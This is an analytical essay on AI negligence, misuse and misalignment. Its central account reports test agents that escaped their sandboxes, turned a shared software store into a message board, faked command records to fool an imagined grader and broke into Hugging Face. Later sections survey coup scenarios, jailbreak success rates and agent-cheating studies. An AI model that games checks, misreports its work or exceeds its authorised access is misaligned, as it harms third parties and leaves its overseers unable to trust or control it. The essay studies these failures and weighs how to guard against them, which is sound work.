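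The engineers could assume the driver would brake while she assumed the car would, so each part of the arrangement might seem tolerable to the people responsible for it. Somebody at Uber needed to ask what would happen when neither the driver nor the car braked.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however careful their operators are. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully anticipate, and trouble spreads faster than people can intervene. His leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Adding safeguards may not solve the problem, because each one makes the system more complicated. Perrow's theory shifts some of the blame from the operator on duty to whoever decided to run the system, since that person could have known that an accident would come eventually.

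*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists organisational risks as one of four main sources of AI catastrophe, alongside malicious use, racing between developers, and rogue AIs. It therefore covers negligence, which is often left out. One of its examples comes from OpenAI, where researchers tidying up code accidentally reversed the sign of a model's reward, and the model trained overnight to produce the most offensive text it could. Hendrycks and colleagues are more hopeful than Perrow. They recommend a culture in which staff question assumptions and report problems, along with several independent layers of defence, so that one layer can stop what another misses.

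### The warnings before the break-in

The Hugging Face break-in tests all of these ideas. Most of the public evidence about OpenAI's conduct comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The same day, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own findings about the agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

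OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on 898 exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden code, known as a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no direct access to the internet or to each other. But they could install software from a shared internal store.

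The trouble began in training, well before the July tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

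On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and a route into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Over the next week, the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. Staff investigated on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The staff took the store offline, rebuilt it, closed the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't understand that the agents had been communicating with each other, or why it mattered.

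### Twelve hundred agents and an imaginary grader

The new tests involved tens of thousands of agents. Many had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken through the intended flaw, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the new message board, which a stuck agent set up on 8 July.

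Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used this board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But they had also read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automatic grader would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated.

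The agents then put most of their effort into fooling this grader. Some prepared easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack. Others learned to fake the record of their commands, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small tests of the technique. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. It also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to wreck their own runs so the others could learn how the grader reacted.

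The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to learn more about the grader from records there. On 10 July an agent found some Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack. They ran their own commands on dozens of servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

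This effort was useless even by the agents' own standards. Agents that already had the right flag kept attacking another company for days to satisfy a check that did not exist, because OpenAI had built its own version of the grader, which checked only for the flag.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The company found out only because its agents were also attacking OpenAI. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity linked to the shared store. A few hours later, some agents gained full control of a research cluster, and staff began stopping the tests soon afterwards. The next day, staff found credentials among the agents' files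 that matched those stolen from Hugging Face.

### Evidence about the model

The agents' conduct fits the definition of misalignment well. Their instructions were to use only the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was unethical and out of scope, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and were inclined to help their peers. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board and more than 90% of them took part.

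One agent wrote in its chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it acts, that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. A few others kept refusing.

The behaviour also came partly from training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as the run went on. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high reward, which teaches a model that breaking in works.

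None of this suggests that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions to the exercises, while Wijk and colleagues think learning about the grader mattered more. In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary of the joint investigation, that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

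The investigation has limits, some of which the investigators acknowledge. OpenAI chose the period they examined, and they had only six days on its premises. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, although it was one of the two models that took part in the attack. They worry that it was too charitable to the agents and can't rule out that it lied to them. More importantly for negligence, their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and the quality of its response from the investigation. The only outside investigation published with OpenAI's report therefore examined the model and didn't assess whether the company had taken enough care.

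### Evidence about the company

OpenAI ran these tests without several safeguards that protect its products, but its reasons for leaving them out differ. It seems to have had a good reason to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The tests were supposed to measure what the models could do, and the filters would have distorted the results.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI was negligent in leaving out the standing instructions it gives its products. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure over a hundred times rarer in the same tests. But they might also have changed how well the models did on the exercises, so there was some reason to leave them out. A simple instruction to stop and report when a task was impossible would probably have affected the results less.

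The lack of monitoring is hardest to justify. OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read the chain of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it did not run them on these tests. A monitor that only reads doesn't change a model's score, so the need for accurate measurement doesn't justify leaving it out. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after it knew what to look for.

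An alert might not have been enough. On 27 June a different tool did raise one, and people investigated, but the test kept running. The decision to let it continue looks like the clearest breach in the story. In Hand's terms, the burden of stopping that day was probably a few days' delay to some tests. The staff already knew that agents with strong hacking skills had improvised a way to communicate and were moving through the network. They couldn't have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but they could have expected harm of that general kind, which is usually all that foreseeability requires.

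The response on 5 July is easier to defend. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the holes it had found and waited until the rebuilt version was running. That might count as reasonable care if judged only by what the responders knew. But other people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet in late May. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so OpenAI couldn't easily defend itself by saying the news never reached the right manager. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this kind of organisational failure, in which several people each hold part of a warning.

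OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The first wording concedes only that an earlier response was possible, while the second comes close to admitting a breach of duty, although OpenAI qualified both with a reference to hindsight.

OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for tests and reinforcement learning runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under California's rules of evidence, a plaintiff in a negligence case can't use changes like these to prove that the old arrangements were inadequate, because companies might otherwise avoid fixing a danger for fear that the fix would be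 used against them.

Hugging Face would run into other obstacles if it sued for negligence. In 2019 California's Supreme Court held that businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak could not recover purely economic losses, such as lost income, through negligence claims. It isn't obvious whether copied code and stolen credentials are more like lost income or damaged property. OpenAI could also point to the flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and this might reduce any award.

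### California's suit

State governments responded first. In August 2026 a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). The Iowa Attorney General, a member of the coalition, complained that OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its model attacked another company. This is an accusation of carelessness, and it would still apply even if the model had been misaligned.

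California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, removed their protections, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

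The complaint relies on California's laws against public nuisance and unfair competition, although much of this sounds like negligence. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the community shares, such as its safety. These laws suit a state because it doesn't have to show that it suffered the damage and can ask a judge to stop the conduct. California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices in question, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Florida, which sued OpenAI earlier over harm to chatbot users, did include claims for negligence and strict liability, as ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports.

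California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. This claim may be easier to prove than carelessness, because the court could compare what OpenAI promised with what it has since disclosed, including that its monitors weren't running on these tests. To decide whether OpenAI was careless, the court would have to weigh the burden of a precaution against an unknown probability of harm.

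California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give detailed information about the incidents (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

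Without those details, the number is hard to interpret. If staff knew about the eighty escapes before July, it would be very difficult to call the attack unforeseeable. If OpenAI found most of them afterwards by searching old records, they would be evidence of poor monitoring more than of ignored warnings. Some may have been trivial. The evidence for a careless culture is also mixed, since OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models after the attack, at what it describes as significant cost. But the pause may reflect a change of priorities in July more than the priorities OpenAI had in June.

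The two sides also seem to disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In the technical report, OpenAI says that its own alert revealed the problem on 19 July and that it called Hugging Face the next day. The difference matters fairly little to whether OpenAI took enough care, because on either account the attack had been over for about a week when OpenAI found out.

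The allegations remain unproven. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He also pointed to the reports and new safeguards the company had produced since July.

### Does an unsolved problem excuse a company?

Pusateri is right that other companies have the problem. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But this is an incomplete defence against a charge of carelessness. The tug owners in 1932 could also have pointed out that storms threatened every tug on the coast. The charge depends on what a company did about the danger, and a comparison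 with other laboratories would need evidence of how they guard and monitor their own tests. Even if they were all equally lax, a court could follow Hand and find that the whole industry had taken too little care.

The reply is stronger when applied to alignment. Nobody yet knows how to train a highly capable model that reliably stays within its instructions, and the law doesn't require the impossible. A court would probably not call OpenAI careless merely because its research model was misaligned. It might still ask about specific choices in training, such as whether the company should have noticed sooner that it was rewarding break-ins.

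But the same ignorance increases the care a company owes in the safeguards around the model. A zoo can't train a tiger to be safe, so it needs a strong fence and someone to watch the gate. In Hand's formula, a developer who can't make a model trustworthy faces a higher probability of harm, so each precaution that contains the harm is worth more. A company that tells the public that misalignment is a serious, unsolved problem has also admitted that it could foresee harm.

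Containment may be unreliable too. The agents got out partly through unknown flaws, even though OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. If neither training nor containment can be trusted, the remaining precaution is to postpone the test, as Perrow's theory would suggest. People would then have to go without what they would have learned from it. OpenAI argues that such tests make its models safer, because it has to know what a model can do before it can choose safeguards. This benefit is real but smaller for a prototype that the company never intended to release, and it doesn't explain why the test had to run without monitors.

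How negligent a developer is also depends on when the failure happens. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Before July 2026, a developer could argue with some plausibility that an attack on this scale was hard to imagine. OpenAI has since publicly called it a "warning shot" for the world, so a company that runs similar tests without monitors in 2027 will have a much weaker excuse.

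## The argument for giving misuse and negligence equal attention

To prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, a company can study why its models cheat, or it can run the monitors it already has. It should probably do both. But researchers, money and computing power are scarce, and many people in AI safety think misalignment has the first claim on them. The argument for giving misuse and negligence as much attention has four premises:

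1. The worst outcomes of misuse and negligence are about as bad as the worst outcomes of misalignment.
2. Misuse and negligence are already doing harm, and they become dangerous with less capable AI.
3. Solving alignment would leave misuse and negligence in place.
4. Extra effort on misuse and negligence would do about as much good as extra effort on misalignment.

People who put misalignment first have a reply to each of these, though some of the replies prove less than they seem to.

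### How bad the worst misuse could be

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the ministries, and enough refusals can bring a ruler down. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check. They examine how a small group, or even one person, could seize a country using systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

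One way to misuse AI is to openly replace people with AI that answers to a single leader. For example, a head of state could press for military robots that put the leader's orders above everyone else's. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could order its AI workers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would build it into the one after that. The armed forces could eventually be using systems that obeyed someone outside the chain of command. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup or hack into the army's robots. They might not need to control many robots, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

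Davidson and colleagues give the example of a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a US government AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Then he starts to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon, so he has his AI workers make all future systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces buy drones and tanks that run on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. His AI does what he intends at every step, so this is a case of developer misuse without misalignment.

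The story assumes AI far more capable than any that exists today, and armed forces that trust it with weapons. It shows how a coup could happen but gives little idea of how likely one is.

The other common example is an engineered pathogen. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried to spread anthrax. It had money and trained scientists, but it sprayed a strain that vets use in vaccines, and nobody fell ill. AI might supply the expertise such a group lacks. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse*, separates this danger from that of specialised design tools, which might help experts make something worse than any natural disease. A small group with both kinds of help could do enormous damage, because a contagious disease spreads by itself.

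Companies train their models to refuse such requests, with fairly good results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, includes attempts to trick models into helping with biological weapons. An attempt had a 2.9% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, someone who made 50 against GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a company might close the account long before then, and someone who got an answer from a chatbot would still have much more to do to produce a working weapon.

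The usual reply is that we can deter bad people or, failing that, outlive them. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for decades, but he died in 1975 and Spaniards voted in free elections two years later. An AI that took control of the world would not grow old or have reason to fear prison, so humanity might never regain control.

This is a reasonable but incomplete answer to the pathogen example. Even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. But the threat of punishment would do little to stop a cult that looked forward to the end of the world.

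The argument for putting misalignment first is much weaker when applied to coups. Franco's regime ended because the people who ran it after his death chose to change it. A dictator with an AI workforce wouldn't need such people, and could order the AI to keep enforcing the same rules forever. Any coup leader would also have to trust AI with a great deal of power and little human supervision, since most people would oppose the plot, and this could give a misaligned AI its best opportunity to take over.

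The two outcomes may still not be equally bad. Most dictators want subjects, and many care about somebody, while a misaligned AI might have no use for people at all. Davidson has argued that rule by one person might be even worse than rule by AI, but this seems hard to defend if the AI would kill everyone. The comparison also depends on how much weight someone gives to permanence, which matters enormously to people who care about future generations and less to those who mainly want to prevent the deaths of people alive now.

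Negligence is hard to compare with misuse and misalignment because it has no worst outcome of its own. A careless company might let a terrorist use its model, or might release a misaligned one, and the result would be as bad as the misuse or misalignment it failed to prevent.

### What is already happening

Misuse becomes dangerous sooner than misalignment because a human attacker can make up for what the AI lacks. The attacker brings the motive, money and patience, and needs AI only for the difficult or slow parts. An AI trying to seize power by itself would have to manage every part while its developers tried to stop it.

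Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation in September 2025 in which hackers used Claude, the company's AI model, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic is highly confident that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was responsible. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. They also broke the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

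Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the hacking campaign, and people made a few important decisions. The campaign breached only a small number of its targets. Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found or invented passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. An AI this unreliable would have struggled to run such a campaign for its own purposes, but it was good enough for spies who could correct it. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which did not name the victims. Other cases have followed, and another Anthropic report on misuse, from September 2026, covers dozens of labelled groups.

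AI has become far better at hacking since then. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI then built harder tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest one, a well-defended network in which nobody had deliberately left a way in.

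*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building this network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time. The Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI staff had not seen in earlier tests.

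These conditions were easier than those a criminal would face. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. Still, AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber capability. A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal.

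The skills shown in results like these would also help a misaligned agent, though people often treat the results as evidence about misuse. In hacking, misuse had only a short head start, with about ten months between the spying campaign and the Hugging Face break-in. It may have a longer one in biology, where an attacker needs a laboratory and someone to do the physical work as well as a computer.

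### Counting incidents by cause

Nobody has a good count of how much harm each cause has done so far. The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, relies heavily on press reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Some of that increase may come from journalists paying more attention to AI. News stories also rarely establish whether a company took reasonable care, so negligence is especially hard to count this way.

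The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks by cause, but it counts risks that people have described, some of which may never have happened. Slattery and colleagues (2024), who compiled it, collected 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications. These sources attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to people. They presented 35% as intentional and 37% as unintentional, and left the rest unclear or unspecified. These figures mostly reflect which risks people who write about AI risk think are worth listing.

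A newer collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, covers only complaints about misbehaving agents. It contains 3,607 complaints that users posted in public, sorted by a language model, including 622 reports of destructive actions and 237 of unauthorised access. The model rated 79% of the incidents negligible or minor and 3.4% (121 incidents) severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and users may blame the agent when their own instructions were bad.

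Someone could build an equally long list of scams and fake nude pictures, so the totals would mostly reflect which examples people chose to collect, rather than how much harm each cause does. People already misuse AI and companies are already careless with it, but it is much harder to show that these causes do more harm than misalignment.

### Misalignment in the laboratory

Defenders of a misalignment-first view used to have little to cite except arguments and small experiments, but they can now also cite measurements of widely used models. Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which it counts as a sign of possible loss of control. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without telling anyone.

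Models differ widely in how often they cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test has only 25 scenarios, so small differences mean little. Faisal reports that the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between Google's two models is too large to be due to chance, so developers can apparently do a lot to reduce this kind of cheating.

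Cheating also turns up in tests that weren't designed to look for it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AISI, reports cheating in all the institute's capability tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models examined in AISI's hacking exercises tried to get around the rules, and that GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

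A low rate of cheating by single agents may not hold when many agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' earlier work. Of the agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still did so after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat.

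The cheating also carried over to new tasks. When Vaid gave agents a fresh problem and no teammates' work to copy, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. A company that tests its agents one at a time could badly underestimate how often they will cheat in a group.

These measurements make it harder to dismiss misalignment as speculation, but they show AI systems cheating on tasks, which is very different from taking over the world. The evidence on misuse has a similar limit, since a spying campaign doesn't show that a coup is likely.

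The other reply is that past incidents are weak evidence about events with no precedent. If a type of catastrophe had a 26% chance of happening each year, ten years would still pass without one about 5% of the time, so a quiet decade wouldn't rule out a risk that high. AI systems also change every year, which makes old records less useful.

That is correct, but it applies equally to the catastrophes cited in the argument for prioritizing misuse. Nobody has used AI to carry out a coup or start a pandemic. Past incidents are a good reason to spend money on the harms that keep happening, such as fraud and break-ins. They are much less useful for deciding how to divide effort between preventing an AI-enabled coup and preventing an AI takeover.

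### What would remain after solving alignment

Suppose researchers found a reliable way to make AI do what its developer and user intend. Dr Reeves's plan depends on this, and a terrorist would also benefit if the safeguards failed. An AI that was "aligned" in a more ambitious sense would have good values and refuse to help either person, though somebody would have to choose those values.

Negligence would also remain, because a solution works only if companies use it, just as radios helped only the tug owners who bought them. If a reliable alignment method added three months to training, some companies would be tempted to skip it.

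People who put misalignment first can accept all this and still point out that good intentions do not help without alignment. The would-be dictator's intentions made no difference once he had lost all control of his AI, and the same would be true of a well-meaning developer's. This matters most for developers who trust their own motives. A company that mainly fears misuse has a reason to rush to build powerful AI before someone worse does, but if alignment is still unsolved when it succeeds, the company could cause the disaster itself.

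But the reply overlooks that careful people can leave an AI switched off if they can't align it. A company that takes reasonable care will test a system and hold it back if it doesn't follow instructions reliably. The company has to know that something is wrong, so good intentions aren't enough. Still, work against negligence can reduce the danger from misalignment even if nobody ever solves the technical problem.

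A good outcome requires both that AI does what people intend and that people don't use it for something terrible. If the chance of the first is 50%, the chance of the second is 90%, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 45%. Raising the 50% to 55% would bring it to 49.5%, while raising the 90% to 95% would bring it only to 47.5%. The same five-point improvement does more good where things are more likely to go wrong.

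People who expect alignment to be difficult have a good reason to work on it, provided they can improve the odds as easily there as elsewhere. People who expect companies to solve it in the normal course of business have more reason to worry about who will control the resulting AI. Different views of how hard alignment is probably explain much of the disagreement over priorities, even among people who agree that alignment doesn't prevent misuse.

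### Where extra effort would do the most good

Spending another million dollars on a terrible and urgent danger can still be a poor use of the money if it would hardly reduce the danger. The premise about extra effort therefore bears most directly on what anyone should do.

Work on misuse can produce quick results. OpenAI tests its models with requests designed to trick them into giving forbidden help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of these requests, while OpenAI's later Astra model refused 91.5%, reducing the share that got through by almost four-fifths. Real attackers will look for tricks that aren't in OpenAI's tests, so the improvement outside the laboratory may be smaller.

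Negligence might be even easier to reduce, because many of the precautions already exist. OpenAI, for example, had monitors before the Hugging Face break-in but wasn't using them. Persuading a company to use its monitors may take an auditor or a lawsuit, but not a scientific discovery. Most auditors and lawyers couldn't do alignment research, so employing more of them needn't slow that research down.

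Some kinds of misuse also get very little attention. Davidson considers coups about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected. He thinks the case for working on them would be strong even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. Suppose a thousand people worked on AI takeover and ten on coups. An eleventh person working on coups would probably find important and fairly easy projects that nobody had started, while another person on AI takeover might not. This argument weakens as more people work on coups, and it doesn't apply to the filters against everyday misuse that companies already pay large teams to maintain.

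The reply is that misalignment is technically harder to solve, so work on it must start earlier. A team that builds filters against misuse can learn from the attacks that get through, and can often repair a filter within days. But the developers of a deceptively aligned AI might discover the misalignment only after giving the AI real power, when it could be too late to fix. They would need a solution before giving it that power, and some research takes years however many people work on it.

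This is a good reason to start early, but a weaker reason to give misalignment a larger share of the money, since each extra dollar may achieve less on a harder problem. Some protections against misuse also take years. Countries can't quickly build vaccine factories, improve the ventilation in every school, or replace the old computers that run hospitals and power stations.

### An example with numbers

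Even if two dangers matter equally, they may not deserve equal shares of the effort. Suppose a society has ten units of effort to divide between misalignment and misuse, and spends x of them on misalignment. With invented numbers, the remaining chance of catastrophe is:

0.10 · exp(−0.2x) + 0.05 · exp(−0.4(10 − x))

Here exp is the exponential function. With no effort on either problem, misalignment would contribute a risk of 10% and misuse 5%. Each unit of effort spent on misalignment removes about 18% of the remaining misalignment risk, while each unit spent on misuse removes about 33% of the remaining misuse risk.

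A little effort is at first equally useful against misalignment or misuse. Misalignment is twice as large a risk, but misuse responds twice as fast to effort, so both risks initially fall at a rate of 2 percentage points per unit of effort. After that, returns diminish faster for misuse.

Total risk is lowest when a little more effort would reduce it equally in either area. That happens when 0.2x equals 0.4(10 − x), so x is about 6.7 and misalignment gets two-thirds of the effort. The total remaining risk is then about 4.0%, compared with 4.4% for an even split. Putting all the effort into misalignment leaves 6.4%, because it does nothing to reduce the risk from misuse, and putting it all into misuse leaves 10.1%.

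The even split is slightly wrong in this example, but ignoring misuse altogether is a much bigger mistake, so someone who doesn't know the true numbers could reasonably choose something near an even split. Even if both risks started at 10% and nothing else changed, an even split wouldn't be exactly right, because the best amount to spend on misalignment would be about 5.5 units.

The example also shows why the difficulty of misalignment doesn't by itself determine how much effort it should get. If effort on misalignment worked twice as well as originally assumed, its best share would fall from 6.7 units to 5.9, because fewer units would be enough. If each unit removed only about 1% of the misalignment risk, the best share would fall further, to 2.4 units, because most effort spent on misalignment would be wasted. Misalignment deserves the largest share when it is hard enough to need a lot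 of work but not so hard that the work achieves little.

All of this rests on strong assumptions. The formula treats the two catastrophes as equally bad and adds their probabilities. It assumes that effort can move freely between them, although an expert on vaccines can't easily become an expert on neural networks. It leaves out negligence, which would need its own term. It also doesn't include timing, so it can't represent the claim that alignment research has to start first.

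Some work reduces more than one danger, though the argument for equal attention also assumes that none does. A monitor, for example, can catch both a malicious user and a misaligned agent. The more the work overlaps, the less it matters how people divide the rest. However, some measures against one danger might make another worse.

### What AI researchers think

Surveys offer some evidence, mostly indirect, of how experts rank these dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI. Of these, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

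Field found two clusters of opinion about AI. One group sees future AI as a tool that people can control and switch off. The other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Field did not ask anyone to compare misuse with misalignment, but people in the first group who worry about AI presumably worry mainly about those who build and use it.

The split partly follows people's jobs. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means strong agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. That might mean the arguments persuade people who learn about them, or that worried people are more likely to study them. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and about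 nine in ten of the people Field invited did not reply.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) came closer to a ranking in a larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how much concern various possible developments deserve. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, each got 73%. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong ranked below all of these.

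This may not support paying at least as much attention to misuse, because people can find a development more worrying when it is more likely, even if another would be much worse. In the same survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% from AI in general and 10% from humans' inability to control AI. The second number should not be higher than the first, since loss of control is only one of the ways AI could have that result. Different people answered the two questions, and naming the cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The researchers also answered in 2023, before AI agents had broken into computer systems, either on a spy's orders or on their own initiative.

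## How work on misalignment affects misuse, and the reverse

Work on misalignment often affects misuse, and the reverse, which makes it harder to divide effort between them. Suppose the developer in the hosting example gets its agent to do exactly what the user wants. The agent no longer strays onto other firms' servers on its own, but it is also a better tool for the employee with a grudge, who can order the attack without worrying that the agent will misunderstand and delete his own files.

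### Why a reliable AI helps whoever controls it

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present this conflict as a dilemma about AGI, by which they mean AI that surpasses humans in virtually all mental abilities. A misaligned AGI might take over, because power and resources help with almost any goal and it would be able to get them. An aligned AGI would give certain people the use of the same abilities, and they might use them to subjugate everyone else. They would need the AGI to be aligned, because misuse on that scale takes many steps and would probably fail if the AGI abandoned the plan partway through to pursue its own goals.

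Some philosophers doubt that a misaligned AGI would seek power, because it might have more direct ways to reach its goal, or might act on habits learned in training and never plan towards a goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it could use the direct ways and also seek power, and that training might produce power-seeking habits if these proved useful. They consider the danger credible but not established.

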